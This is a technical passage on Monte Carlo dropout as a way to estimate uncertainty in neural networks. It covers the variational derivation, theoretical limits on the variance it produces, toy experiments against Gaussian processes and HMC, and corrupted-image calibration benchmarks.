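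Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of realistic size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q from a chosen family, and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q‖r) is the average of ln(q/r) under q, and is zero only when q and r are the same.

In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, dropout defines the variational family. Suppose hidden unit k has output h_k and outgoing weights m_k. Dropout multiplies h_k by z_k, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Since (z_k h_k) m_k = h_k (z_k m_k), setting the unit's output to zero has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero. Each mask, or choice of z_k for every unit, therefore selects one set of weights, and random masks define a distribution q over sets of weights. Ten units give 2^10 = 1,024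 masks, and so 1,024 networks. All of them share the trained weights M, and if p is fixed, training can adjust only M.

### Training as approximate inference

The next part of the argument shows that ordinary dropout training already moves q towards the posterior.

1. For N training examples, KL(q‖posterior) equals −Σ E_q[ln P(y_n | x_n, W)] + KL(q‖prior), plus a constant that does not depend on q. Here E_q is an average over masks and W is the set of weights that a mask selects. The first term is small when the networks in q fit the data, and the second is small when q stays near the prior.
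2. Averaging over every mask would take too long. Dropout training draws one random mask per example instead, which gives an unbiased estimate of the first term. If each target is the network's output f plus Gaussian noise, the estimate for one example is (y_n − f)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. In classification it is the cross-entropy.
3. Let the prior give every weight a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/l². Then KL(q‖prior) is approximately (1 − p)(l²/2)‖M‖² plus a constant, where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared trained weights. This is a weight decay penalty.
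4. Multiplying everything by σ²/N gives the average of ½(y_n − f)² plus λ‖M‖², with λ = (1 − p) l² σ² / (2N). This is the standard loss for dropout training with weight decay λ.

An engineer who has trained a network in this way can therefore apply MC dropout without retraining it. The formula for λ also gives the noise variance that the training settings imply, σ² = 2Nλ / [(1 − p) l²]. With 1,000 examples, λ = 0.0001, p = 0.2 and l = 1, the variance is 0.25.

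Step 3 has a problem because the KL divergence between q and the prior is infinite. The masks put all of q's probability on isolated points, whereas the prior is a smooth density. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a narrow Gaussian. Its width doesn't affect the gradient for M, so training is unaffected. But the constant grows without limit as the width shrinks, which is a problem when using the objective to choose l. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, notes this and proposes a prior over the finite set of numbers a computer can store. The penalty then depends on M and p as before, and the constant no longer diverges.

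Gal and Ghahramani present their result as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its covariance function determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani write this covariance as an average over all possible hidden units and then sample K of them, which yields a network with K hidden units. This finite network approximates the Gaussian process, and q in turn approximates the network's posterior.

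### The mean and variance from T passes

Each stochastic forward pass draws one network from q. The average of the T outputs estimates the predictive mean. The predictive variance is σ² plus the variance of the outputs across passes. If five passes give 9.6, 10.1, 10.4, 9.9 and 10.0, the mean is 10.0 and the variance across passes is 0.068, so with σ² = 0.25 the predictive variance is 0.318. In this model σ² is the same for every input, so only the variance across passes can distinguish a familiar input from an unfamiliar one. A classifier has no separate noise term like σ².

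Running more passes gives a more precise estimate of the spread of q, but it does not bring q closer to the posterior. If q has too little spread at some input, the estimate will still be too low after a million passes.

### The variance of a linear network

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, calculated this spread for a very simple network, correcting and extending an analysis that Ian Osband published in 2016. The network has no input. It adds up K weights, each of which dropout removes with probability p, and it has to predict targets whose average is y:

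f = z_1 w_1 + … + z_K w_K

The units are interchangeable, so Verdoja and Kyrki assume that training gives them all the same weight w. The number of units left on has mean K(1 − p) and variance Kp(1 − p). The output therefore has mean K(1 − p)w and variance Kp(1 − p)w².

Training minimises the expected squared distance from y, which is the variance of the output plus [K(1 − p)w − y]². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = y / (K − Kp + p), and so

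variance = K p (1 − p) y² / (K − Kp + p)²

This formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in them. Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula by training networks of 500 units on 3,200 targets with a mean of 10, then running a million passes.

| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the targets | Variance from the formula | Measured variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
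| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 |

The variance of an average of n measurements is usually the variance of one measurement divided by n. Here that rises about a hundredfold, from 0.0003 for the less noisy targets to 0.031 for the noisier ones. The measured dropout variance rose by only 31% at p = 0.2 and 16% at p = 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the departures from the formula to sampling noise. Training may also have left the weights slightly unequal, which would raise the dropout variance because it depends on the sum of the squared weights.

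σ² accounts for the noise in a single new measurement. The spread across passes, however, is supposed to show the uncertainty in the network's estimate of the average, and that uncertainty should shrink with more data and grow with more noise.

The variance also grows with the square of the predicted value. For large K it is close to p y² / [(1 − p)K], so the standard deviation is a fixed percentage of the prediction. With K = 500 units, it is 2.2% at p = 0.2 and 4.5% at p = 0.5. If the targets were temperatures, switching from Celsius to kelvin would multiply the variance of a 10 °C (283 K) prediction by about 800, even though the evidence would be the same.

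Verdoja and Kyrki then trained a small non-linear network with one input and one output on 32,000 examples. On noisy data with a constant mean, the variance of the network's predictions depended on whether the last layer had a bias, a constant that dropout never removes. With a bias, training reduced all the weights to zero and made the bias equal to the mean, so the variance vanished despite the noise. Without a bias, the variance was the same everywhere and increased with the dropout rate. On noise-free curves, again without a bias, the uncertainty rose and fell with the height of the curve.

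These networks were small, and dropout just before the last linear layer makes the scaling especially visible. Non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can reduce the scaling, so Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

### Gaps between well-known regions

The linear network has no inputs, so it cannot show whether uncertainty rises in unfamiliar places. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks that do have inputs. Their Theorem 2 concerns a single hidden layer of ReLUs, with dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs:

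f(x) = b + Σ z_k w_k r_k(x), where r_k(x) = max(0, a_k(x))

Here a_k(x), the signal entering unit k, is an affine function of x. The theorem is that the variance of f(x) across masks is convex in x.

1. Dropout does not touch the inputs, so r_k(x) is the same on every pass. Only the z_k vary. They are independent, and each has variance p(1 − p), so the variance of f(x) is p(1 − p) Σ w_k² r_k(x)².
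2. The function r_k(x)² is zero where a_k(x) is negative and equals a_k(x)² elsewhere. It is convex, meaning that between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining its values there.
3. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is convex.

If the variance is 0.01 at one cluster of training data and 0.03 at another, it can be at most 0.02 halfway between them, however wide the gap. The proof holds however the weights were chosen, so a better optimizer or a different prior cannot remove this limit. When Foong and colleagues trained a network of 50 hidden units directly to produce a variance with a peak in the middle, the closest it came was a nearly flat convex curve.

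The theorem allows the variance to rise beyond the outermost data. Its restriction matters most when there are few input variables, as in a map with unmeasured areas between weather stations. With thousands of variables, a new input seldom lies directly between old ones. Near-exact inference in the same kind of network did produce a rise in variance between data points, so the Bayesian model itself does not cause its absence.

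A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance as closely as desired on a closed, bounded set of inputs. This holds for every dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1, again without dropout on the inputs.

A simple construction shows why the second layer helps. Suppose two of its units both output s(x), and the final layer weights them +1 and −1. Their combined contribution is (z_1 − z_2)s(x), which has mean 0 and variance 2p(1 − p)s(x)². The first layer can shape s(x) freely, for example to peak in the gap, while other units produce the mean. Masks in the first layer add unwanted noise, but spreading each signal over many units averages that noise out.

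Theorem 3 fails at any depth if dropout also acts on the inputs, as it does in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, which puts dropout before every weight layer. Consider a network with one input variable. With probability p the network receives 0 whatever the true input x, so its output on those passes has the same distribution for every x. Call the mean of that distribution c. If the overall mean prediction at x is m(x), the variance there is at least p[m(x) − c]² / (1 − p). If the mean predictions at two inputs differ by 10, at least one of them is 5 or more away from c. With p = 0.1, the variance at that input is then at least about 2.8, however much training data there is at that input.

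Theorem 3 also does not show that training will find the right weights. Foong and colleagues started deep networks from weights that already gave a suitable rise in uncertainty in the gap, but the rise disappeared when they continued with normal training. They conclude that the training objective is at least partly responsible. In their comparisons on two clusters of data, MC dropout's standard deviation between the clusters was often about a tenth of the correct value, and extra layers did not help. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) likewise reports that MC dropout's variance stayed constant across a gap where a Gaussian process's uncertainty increased.

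### Confidence far from the data

Very distant inputs are a separate problem. Hein and colleagues proved a theorem about single ReLU networks. They did not state a result for MC dropout, but one for such inputs follows from their theorem in three steps.

1. Fix one mask. What remains is an ordinary ReLU network, so as almost any input moves outward, the softmax probability of some class tends to 1.
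2. Different masks may favour different classes. There are finitely many masks, so at a great enough distance every one of these networks is almost certain of its own answer.
3. The averaged probability of a class is the sum, over all masks, of the mask's probability times the softmax probability it gives to that class. It therefore tends to the total probability of the masks under which the class wins.

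Far from the data, the confidence of MC dropout therefore tends to the share of masks under which the network predicts the winning class. If the network predicts "car" under 90 of 100 sampled masks, the confidence tends to 0.90. If it predicts "car" under all of them, the confidence tends to 1, as it does for a single network. The theorem's assumptions fail for some masks, such as one that drops a whole layer and leaves the logits constant. These masks contribute fixed probabilities instead, but they are usually rare. For a layer of 20 units and p = 0.5, the chance of dropping all of them is about one in a million.

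The dropout rate strongly affects this limit. For example, suppose there are two classes and 100 active hidden units of equal strength, with 55 pushing the answer towards the first class and 45 towards the second. At p = 0.5, the network favours the first class under about 84% of masks. At p = 0.1, it does so under 99.8% because the masks are more alike. The same trained weights can therefore give a confidence of 0.84 or 0.998 on the same distant input, depending on the dropout rate.

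A Gaussian distribution over the weights gives a firmer guarantee. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* proves, for two classes, that it is enough to put such a distribution on the last layer alone. Let μ be the vector of mean weights, and let v be the variance of the weights in the direction where they are least uncertain. As the input moves outward, the limit of the confidence is at most

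1 / (1 + e^(−b)), where b = ‖μ‖ / √(πv/8)

If μ has length 2 and v is 4, then b is 1.60 and the bound is 0.83. If v falls to 0.04, the bound rises to 0.9999999, which is below 1 but of no practical use. The theorem uses a standard approximation to the averaged probability. When the variance is 4 in every direction, the exact share of weight draws that favour the winning class is 0.84 in the least favourable direction.

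The guarantee holds because a Gaussian gives some probability to weights that reverse the answer. Dropout can only keep or remove the weights that training produced, and every combination of those weights may give the same answer.

In a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) explain why Gaussian weights still do not bring the confidence down to an even split between the classes. As the distance α increases, the mean logit grows in proportion to α and its variance in proportion to α², so the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation settles at a constant. To reach an even split, the variance has to grow faster than α².

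Their remedy adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows as α³, so the ratio shrinks like 1/√α. The added process has negligible variance near the training data, and an engineer can add it to a trained network without changing the mean prediction. Dropout has the same weakness as the unmodified Gaussian version, because each r_k(x)² in the formula from Theorem 2 grows at most in proportion to α².

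### Whether the method is Bayesian

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) that MC dropout approximates the posterior so poorly that it in effect changes the Bayesian model. They call it "essentially non-Bayesian".

One of their arguments is that q gives zero probability to the true model. They generated data from a curve with ten weights and fitted the same kind of model with dropout on each weight. The masks produced 1,024 curves, none of them the true one. By their measure, the divergence from the exact posterior to MC dropout was infinite, whereas for Gaussian approximations it was between 0.8 and 4.2. But any finite collection of networks would fail this test, including a thousand networks drawn from the exact posterior, and the average of those networks could still predict very well.

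Their more damaging point is that dropout arranges the 1,024 curves in the same pattern whatever the data. The curves lie at the fitted weights and at every version of those weights with some entries set to zero. This gives q many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one, and the pattern cannot shift to match a posterior that has several. Gal and Ghahramani had noted that q has many peaks, and Le Folgoc and colleagues call this a design artefact.

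They offer another interpretation, in which the model attaches an on-off switch to each weight, with a prior probability p of being off. Full Bayesian inference would use the data to update beliefs about both the weights and the switches. MC dropout instead finds a single best value for each weight and keeps drawing the switches from their prior. This would explain the linear case, where the spread came entirely from switches whose probabilities the data never changed.

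*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) also treats the noise as part of the prior. It shows that multiplying Gaussian weights by random noise is exactly equivalent to using a prior in which the scale of the weights is random. When the noise acts on a hidden unit, all the weights attached to that unit share one random scale, so the prior tends to shrink them together.

Gal had considered a related possibility in the chapter *Deep Insights*, which starts from a prior that sets all of a unit's weights to exactly zero with some probability and otherwise draws them from a Gaussian. The best approximation to the posterior then has nearly the structure of dropout, except that the data determine how often each unit is off. On this view, ordinary dropout is a substitute for a better method, and trying several dropout rates and keeping the best one partly compensates for the difference.

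### Learning the dropout rate

According to Foong and colleagues, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) points out that duplicating the training data leaves MC dropout's predictions unchanged, and that in a linear model its uncertainty doesn't fall as data accumulate. These are the strongest results against MC dropout in the linear case, but Foong and colleagues add that they assume a fixed dropout rate and fixed weight decay. By the formula in step 4, the weight decay λ should fall as N rises.

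*Deep Insights* answers this criticism for linear regression by optimising p along with the weights. The objective then includes a reward for randomness, which is largest at p = 0.5. This reward stays the same size as N grows, while the penalty for the errors that dropout causes grows with N. The chapter proves that with unlimited data the best dropout rate is 0, so the spread vanishes, as it should.

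Optimising the dropout rate p can turn a spread that never shrinks as data accumulates into one that shrinks far too fast. When the chapter's objective is applied to a single weight that only predicts an average, and the noise and prior variances are both 1, the best rate is p = 1 / (1 + e^(C/2)). Here C = N²y² / (N + 1), N is the number of examples and y is the average target. For y = 0.5 and 10 examples, p is 0.24 and the dropout variance is 0.038, less than half the exact posterior variance of 0.091. For 100 examples, p is about 0.000004 and the dropout variance is about 0.000001, while the exact variance is 0.0099. One weight is an extreme case, because removing it deletes the whole prediction.

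Searching over many values of p means training the network many times. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, call this prohibitive for large models and impossible in reinforcement learning, where data keep arriving during training. Their method learns p by gradient descent together with the weights. For each layer, the loss includes the reward for randomness, −(K/N)[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], where K is the number of units in the layer and N is the number of training examples. This term pushes p towards 0.5, more strongly in larger layers and more weakly as N grows. With 1,000 units, K/N is 1 for 1,000 examples and 0.001 for a million.

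Gradient descent cannot adjust p through an ordinary mask, because a unit is either on or off and a tiny change in p usually changes nothing. Concrete Dropout uses a smooth approximation. For each unit it draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes

s = 10 × [ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(u / (1 − u))]

and multiplies the unit's output by 1 / (1 + e^s). With p = 0.2, this factor is 0.999999 for u = 0.5, exactly one half for u = 0.8, and 0.0003 for u = 0.9. The unit is thus nearly off about 20% of the time, and the factor changes smoothly with p.

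Gal and colleagues report that this method improves performance and calibration on a range of tasks. *Deep Insights* gives mixed evidence on whether the variational objective selects a good dropout rate. The chapter compared rates from 0 to 0.75 in networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. When the assumed noise variance was 0.02 or 0.05, networks whose dropout rates scored well on the objective also predicted test data well. At a noise variance of 0.1, a rate of 0.5 scored best on the objective, but a rate of 0 gave better test predictions. With 1,000 times as much data, the objective and the test results agreed again.

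Gal suggests several explanations, including that the prior outweighs the data when data are scarce, and that the objective is too loose a bound on the quantity it replaces. Another is that p is part of the model rather than the approximation, so changing p changes the posterior being approximated. Le Folgoc and colleagues later made a similar argument. The dependence on p remains a practical concern, and *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives it as the main reason MC dropout is less well calibrated than ensembles.

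## Small experiments where the true uncertainty is known

Foong and colleagues proved in their Theorem 3 what uncertainty a deep dropout network can express, but not what ordinary training will produce. Researchers study that question with toy problems, in which they choose a function and sample training data from it, leaving some region empty. They can then compare a network's predictions with the truth anywhere, including in the empty region.

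The correct uncertainty depends on what the model assumes before it sees any data, as well as on the true function, so the experiments need a reference method. For regression with Gaussian noise, a Gaussian process has exact formulas for its mean and variance at every input. For a small Bayesian network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws a long sequence of weight settings whose distribution approaches the true posterior. A Bayesian network converges to a Gaussian process as its layers widen, so we can use each reference to check the other.

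In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) give another reason to use synthetic problems. A known generating process supplies unlimited test data, so no method can do well by overfitting a fixed benchmark. They consider success on such problems unimpressive, but think failure may reveal a fundamental flaw.

### Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa

The original favourable case uses real data, with a Gaussian process as the reference. Gal and Ghahramani used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the series and had them predict the rest. The networks had four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and a dropout rate of 0.1 or 0.2.

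None of the models continued the periodic rise and fall in the data. At one point far beyond the training period, a five-layer ReLU network with dropout switched off predicted 0, roughly the average of the centred data, with no indication of uncertainty. The Gaussian process's prediction wasn't sensible either, but its uncertainty had grown. With dropout left on, the spread of the ReLU network's predictions also grew. In networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, the spread stayed bounded and was so small that Gal and Ghahramani drew eight standard deviations on the graph instead of two.

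The ReLU network's predictions spread out more as inputs move away from the training data. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that the spread responds to missing data. Under each dropout mask, the output eventually changes linearly with the input, so outputs with different slopes diverge with distance regardless of how much training data there was. A gap between two groups of training points is a harder test.

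*Variational Implicit Processes* (2018) compared dropout with its own method on a record of solar irradiance with five segments of 20 points removed. It reports that dropout interpolated much like its own method but generally with less uncertainty, and that dropout got the mean wrong in one place where the true curve is flat. The paper's method is also an approximation, so the comparison does not show how large the uncertainty should have been.

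### Two clusters with nothing between them

Foong and colleagues placed two clusters of training points in a two-dimensional input space, around (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.05. They set the weight decay to match the prior, as the Bayesian derivation requires, and averaged 500 passes. As stricter references, they drew 250,000 HMC samples for the same kind of network and computed the Gaussian process that such a network approaches as its width grows.

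HMC and the Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. MC dropout's uncertainty was no higher between the clusters than at them, which fits the convexity theorem. Exact inference can also give a convex variance, as in linear regression, but it did not here.

Foong and colleagues then tested networks with one to ten hidden layers, comparing MC dropout's standard deviation with the Gaussian process's at 300 points along the line joining the clusters. Dropout's standard deviation was roughly ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, so it was underconfident where it had data. If the uncertainty is Gaussian, a tenfold shortfall means that a nominal 95% interval contains the true function only about 16% of the time. A prior with a smaller variance reduced the overconfidence between the clusters but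 worsened the underconfidence at them, especially in deep networks.

The problem also appeared in five dimensions. With data clusters in random positions, networks with one or three hidden layers again had too little uncertainty between the clusters, sometimes no more than at the data.

### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, an engineer labels the examples on which a model is least certain, so errors in the uncertainty lead to worse choices of what to label. Foong and colleagues tried this on Naval, a dataset of 11,934 records about ship propulsion with 14 input variables. They started with five random labelled records, added the one with the highest predictive variance, retrained the model from scratch, and repeated this 50 times. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data, averaged over 20 repetitions. Always predicting the mean would score about 1.

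| Model | Choice of records | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout | Highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout | Random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Compared with random choice, choosing by variance cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third but tripled the error of the dropout network with one hidden layer. It made little difference in deeper dropout networks, apart from an improvement of about 10% with three layers.

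In the one-layer network, dropout's uncertainty stayed high in clusters that already had many labelled records. The procedure kept returning to those clusters and missed others entirely. Verdoja and Kyrki's linear network had a similar fault because its spread did not depend on the number of training examples.

Foong and colleagues picked Naval because they had already seen active learning with approximate Bayesian networks fail on it. Earlier studies had often found that active learning did better than random choice. An approximation that gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution also failed on Naval. With one hidden layer it did even worse than dropout, with an error of 0.94 against 0.15 for random choice. The dropout networks had larger errors than the Gaussian process even when both learned from randomly chosen records, so poor uncertainty estimates do not explain the whole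 difference between them.

### A gap in a curve and a hole in a surface

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, reduced the problem to a curve with one input:

f(x) = sin(4x) + r_0 + r_1 x + (r_2 + ½)x²

Here r_0, r_1 and r_2 are random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points between −1.3 and 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The references were a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network with two hidden layers, sampled with a form of HMC.

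More data brought all three methods closer to the true curve. The 95% intervals of both references were narrow near the data and widened in the gap and beyond the outermost points. MC dropout's interval had nearly the same width everywhere for all three training set sizes. The convexity theorem does not apply to networks with two hidden layers, so this nearly constant width came from training, not from a limit on what the network could express.

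In a test with 50 points, raising the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened dropout's interval, but again by a similar amount across the whole range. The spread reacted to noise more than in Verdoja and Kyrki's linear network, but it still did not match the noise level, even when Djupskås and colleagues supplied that level to the loss.

Networks trained from different random starts had similarly flat spreads but different mean curves. In four runs, the mean squared error ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. Pooling the predictions of several such networks made the spread widen in the gap again, because their mean curves differed most where there was no data. The pooled variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. For example, if every network has a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere, and their means have a standard deviation of 0.02 near the data and 0.4 in the gap,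 the pooled standard deviation is 0.10 near the data and 0.41 in the gap.

The pooled result resembled the references even more closely when Djupskås and colleagues trained without dropout. So the widening comes from the separate starts, as in a deep ensemble, and each start requires another training run.

The two-dimensional version used a smooth surface with rapid ripples inside a central circle. All the training points lay outside the circle, so they contained no sign of the ripples, and a good estimate should be uncertain inside it. The Gaussian process's variance was low at the data and high in the circle. MC dropout, now with 124 units in each of its two hidden layers, had constant variance and large errors in the circle. The dropout network needed 10,000 points to reach a fit at the training data similar to the Gaussian process's with 500. This difference makes the sizes of the two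 variances hard to compare, but their patterns across the surface can still be compared.

Djupskås and colleagues write that further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method, but they strongly advise caution in interpreting its uncertainty. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they wrote that MC dropout's estimates are not as reliable as those of traditional Bayesian methods, which they changed to "may not be as reliable" in the version published in January 2026. One weakness of the design is that they kept the weight decay at 0.0001 for every training set, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires it to fall as examples are added. Foong and colleagues, who did match the weight decay to the prior, also found too little uncertainty between clusters.

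### Classes with known probabilities

In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser compared six methods on classification problems with two inputs and two classes. Points of both classes surround the origin. Their distance r from it follows a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, and the distribution's parameters differ between the classes. The true probability of each class can therefore be calculated exactly from r.

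The training sets had between 250 and 10,000 points, most of them within r = 30 in one dataset and r = 20 in the other. Grefsrud and colleagues tested the methods on new points from the same distribution, on points with r between 80 and 120, and on points with r between 700 and 1,000. For MC dropout they used three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, a dropout rate of 0.3 and 200 passes.

Where training data were plentiful, all six methods gave probabilities reasonably close to the true ones. At both outer distances, MC dropout gave one class a probability of about 1 with a spread of about 0, regardless of training set size. An ensemble of 20 networks nearly always did the same. The Gaussian process gave a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty.

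This is compatible with the growing spread at Mauna Loa, because the leading class's margin grows too. Suppose one class's logit leads by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across passes, and further out it leads by 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The lead now varies 20 times as much, yet practically every pass gives that class a probability of 1.

The networks were right about these distant points. One class has a longer tail than the other, and the generating formulas give it a probability above 0.9999999 at r = 80 in both datasets. The Gaussian process's less confident predictions were therefore worse calibrated in the tails. But the networks had almost no training data at such distances to justify their confidence.

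Grefsrud and colleagues also gave both classes the same distribution, so the correct probability of each class was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, MC dropout's probabilities varied greatly with the point's direction from the data and with the training settings. The Gaussian process also had problems on this dataset. Its probabilities stayed near 0.5, but with more data its uncertainty fell to almost zero everywhere.

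On the two main datasets, dropout rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave similar results except in the smallest networks, which also fitted the data worse. Replacing ReLU with tanh lowered the predicted probabilities far from the training data to around 0.8, but MC dropout's uncertainty still did not rise consistently with distance. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their three datasets. However, *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2021) also found that MC dropout did not give high uncertainty to out-of-distribution points in a two-dimensional example.

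### Network size, dimensions and dropout rates

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. The regression tests with an artificial gap used between 32 and 124 units per layer. Grefsrud and colleagues tested networks with up to eight layers of 2,000 units, or about 28 million weights, but those networks had only two inputs. None of these experiments shows how a large image network behaves when its input photographs are blurred or foggy.

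A gap in the training data does not always make a network fail either. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong, Li and colleagues sorted real datasets by one variable at a time, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. An ordinary network was competitive with Bayesian methods on three of the datasets but failed badly on two others, including Naval. The study did not include MC dropout.

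The choice of dropout rate is another limitation. Foong and colleagues used only 0.05 and Djupskås and colleagues only 0.15, and neither learned the rate during training, as Concrete Dropout does. Osband and colleagues did tune the dropout rate, network and weight decay, on random classification problems with two inputs. The tuned dropout network had the same accuracy as a tuned ordinary network, 79.3%, and almost the same ECE, 0.080 compared with 0.078 for the ordinary network.

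They also scored predictions for ten inputs jointly, which can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For example, a fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same unknown side both have a 50% chance of heads on one toss, but two tosses match half the time with the fair coin and every time with the other. On this joint score (lower is better), dropout got 1.35, the ordinary network 1.37 and the best method 0.95. Tuning therefore gave dropout little advantage over the ordinary network. However, the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the result does not show how a tuned dropout network behaves in a gap in the training data.

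## Benchmarks that corrupt the test data by degrees

To test larger networks than those in the toy problems, researchers imitate covariate shift by corrupting the images of a labelled test set in controlled amounts and keeping the labels. They then plot accuracy, ECE and the Brier score against the level of corruption. Ideally, ECE stays low as the corruption increases.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the corrupted images that most of these studies use. Its ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital damage (such as heavy JPEG compression). One extra kind per family brings the total to 19, and CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions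 to smaller images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a network performs on corruptions that were not in its training data.

These benchmarks originally scored networks only by classification error, but later studies added measures of confidence. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) describes the usual procedure for CIFAR-10-C. Researchers compute accuracy, negative log-likelihood and expected calibration error on each of 95 corrupted copies of the 10,000-image test set, average the results over the 19 kinds of corruption at each level of severity, and treat the clean test set as level 0.

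### The comparison of seven methods

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods with this design. They tested plain softmax, temperature scaling, MC dropout, last-layer dropout and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They also tested two versions of stochastic variational inference (SVI), which trains a separate Gaussian distribution for each weight. One version applied SVI to the whole network, and the other applied it only to the last layer.

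For images, they used a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They applied 16 kinds of corruption at five levels, which made 80 corrupted versions of each test set. Each MC dropout prediction averaged 128 passes. They used clean held-out data to fit the temperature and, except on ImageNet, to choose the other settings, including the dropout rate. The table shows results over the 80 versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. A quarter of the versions gave an ECE above the upper quartile.

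| Method on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Median ECE | Upper-quartile ECE | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 |

(Despite the formula that Ovadia and colleagues print, these Brier scores are sums over the classes, since dividing by ten classes would give at most 0.2.)

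MC dropout reduced the median ECE by nearly three quarters, slightly more than the ensemble did. It helped less with the harder corruptions, where it lowered the upper quartile by 40%, compared with 62% for the ensemble. Its upper-quartile ECE of 0.174 was hardly better than the 0.180 from temperature scaling, which needs only one forward pass. The ensemble had the best Brier score, partly because it was the most accurate method under shift. Last-layer dropout had a slightly higher ECE than plain softmax.

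The methods were harder to rank on two other datasets. Criteo contains 37 million records of online advertisements, and the task is to predict whether a user clicks. Ovadia and colleagues corrupted it by randomising each categorical feature with some probability, which imitates how categories appear and disappear over time. The next table gives medians over the corrupted versions.

| Method | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet Brier score | Criteo ECE | Criteo Brier score |
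|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.102 | 0.733 | 0.097 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.726 | 0.113 | 0.391 |
| MC dropout | 0.043 | 0.754 | 0.085 | 0.373 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.032 | 0.667 | 0.100 | 0.366 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.071 | 0.723 | 0.100 | 0.379 |

On Criteo, temperature scaling worsened both ECE and the Brier score. MC dropout had the best ECE, and the ensemble's ECE was no better than plain softmax's. The ensemble had the best Brier score until the probability of replacement passed about 60%, after which MC dropout did better.

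On ImageNet, MC dropout more than halved the ECE but had a worse Brier score than plain softmax. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) studies ensembles using an identity that suggests how this can happen. The Brier score of an averaged prediction equals the average Brier score of the individual predictions minus their variance, summed over the classes. Suppose that in a two-class problem, one pass gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The averaged prediction of 0.5 scores 0.50, and the difference of 0.32 is the sum of the two classes' variances, 0.16 each.

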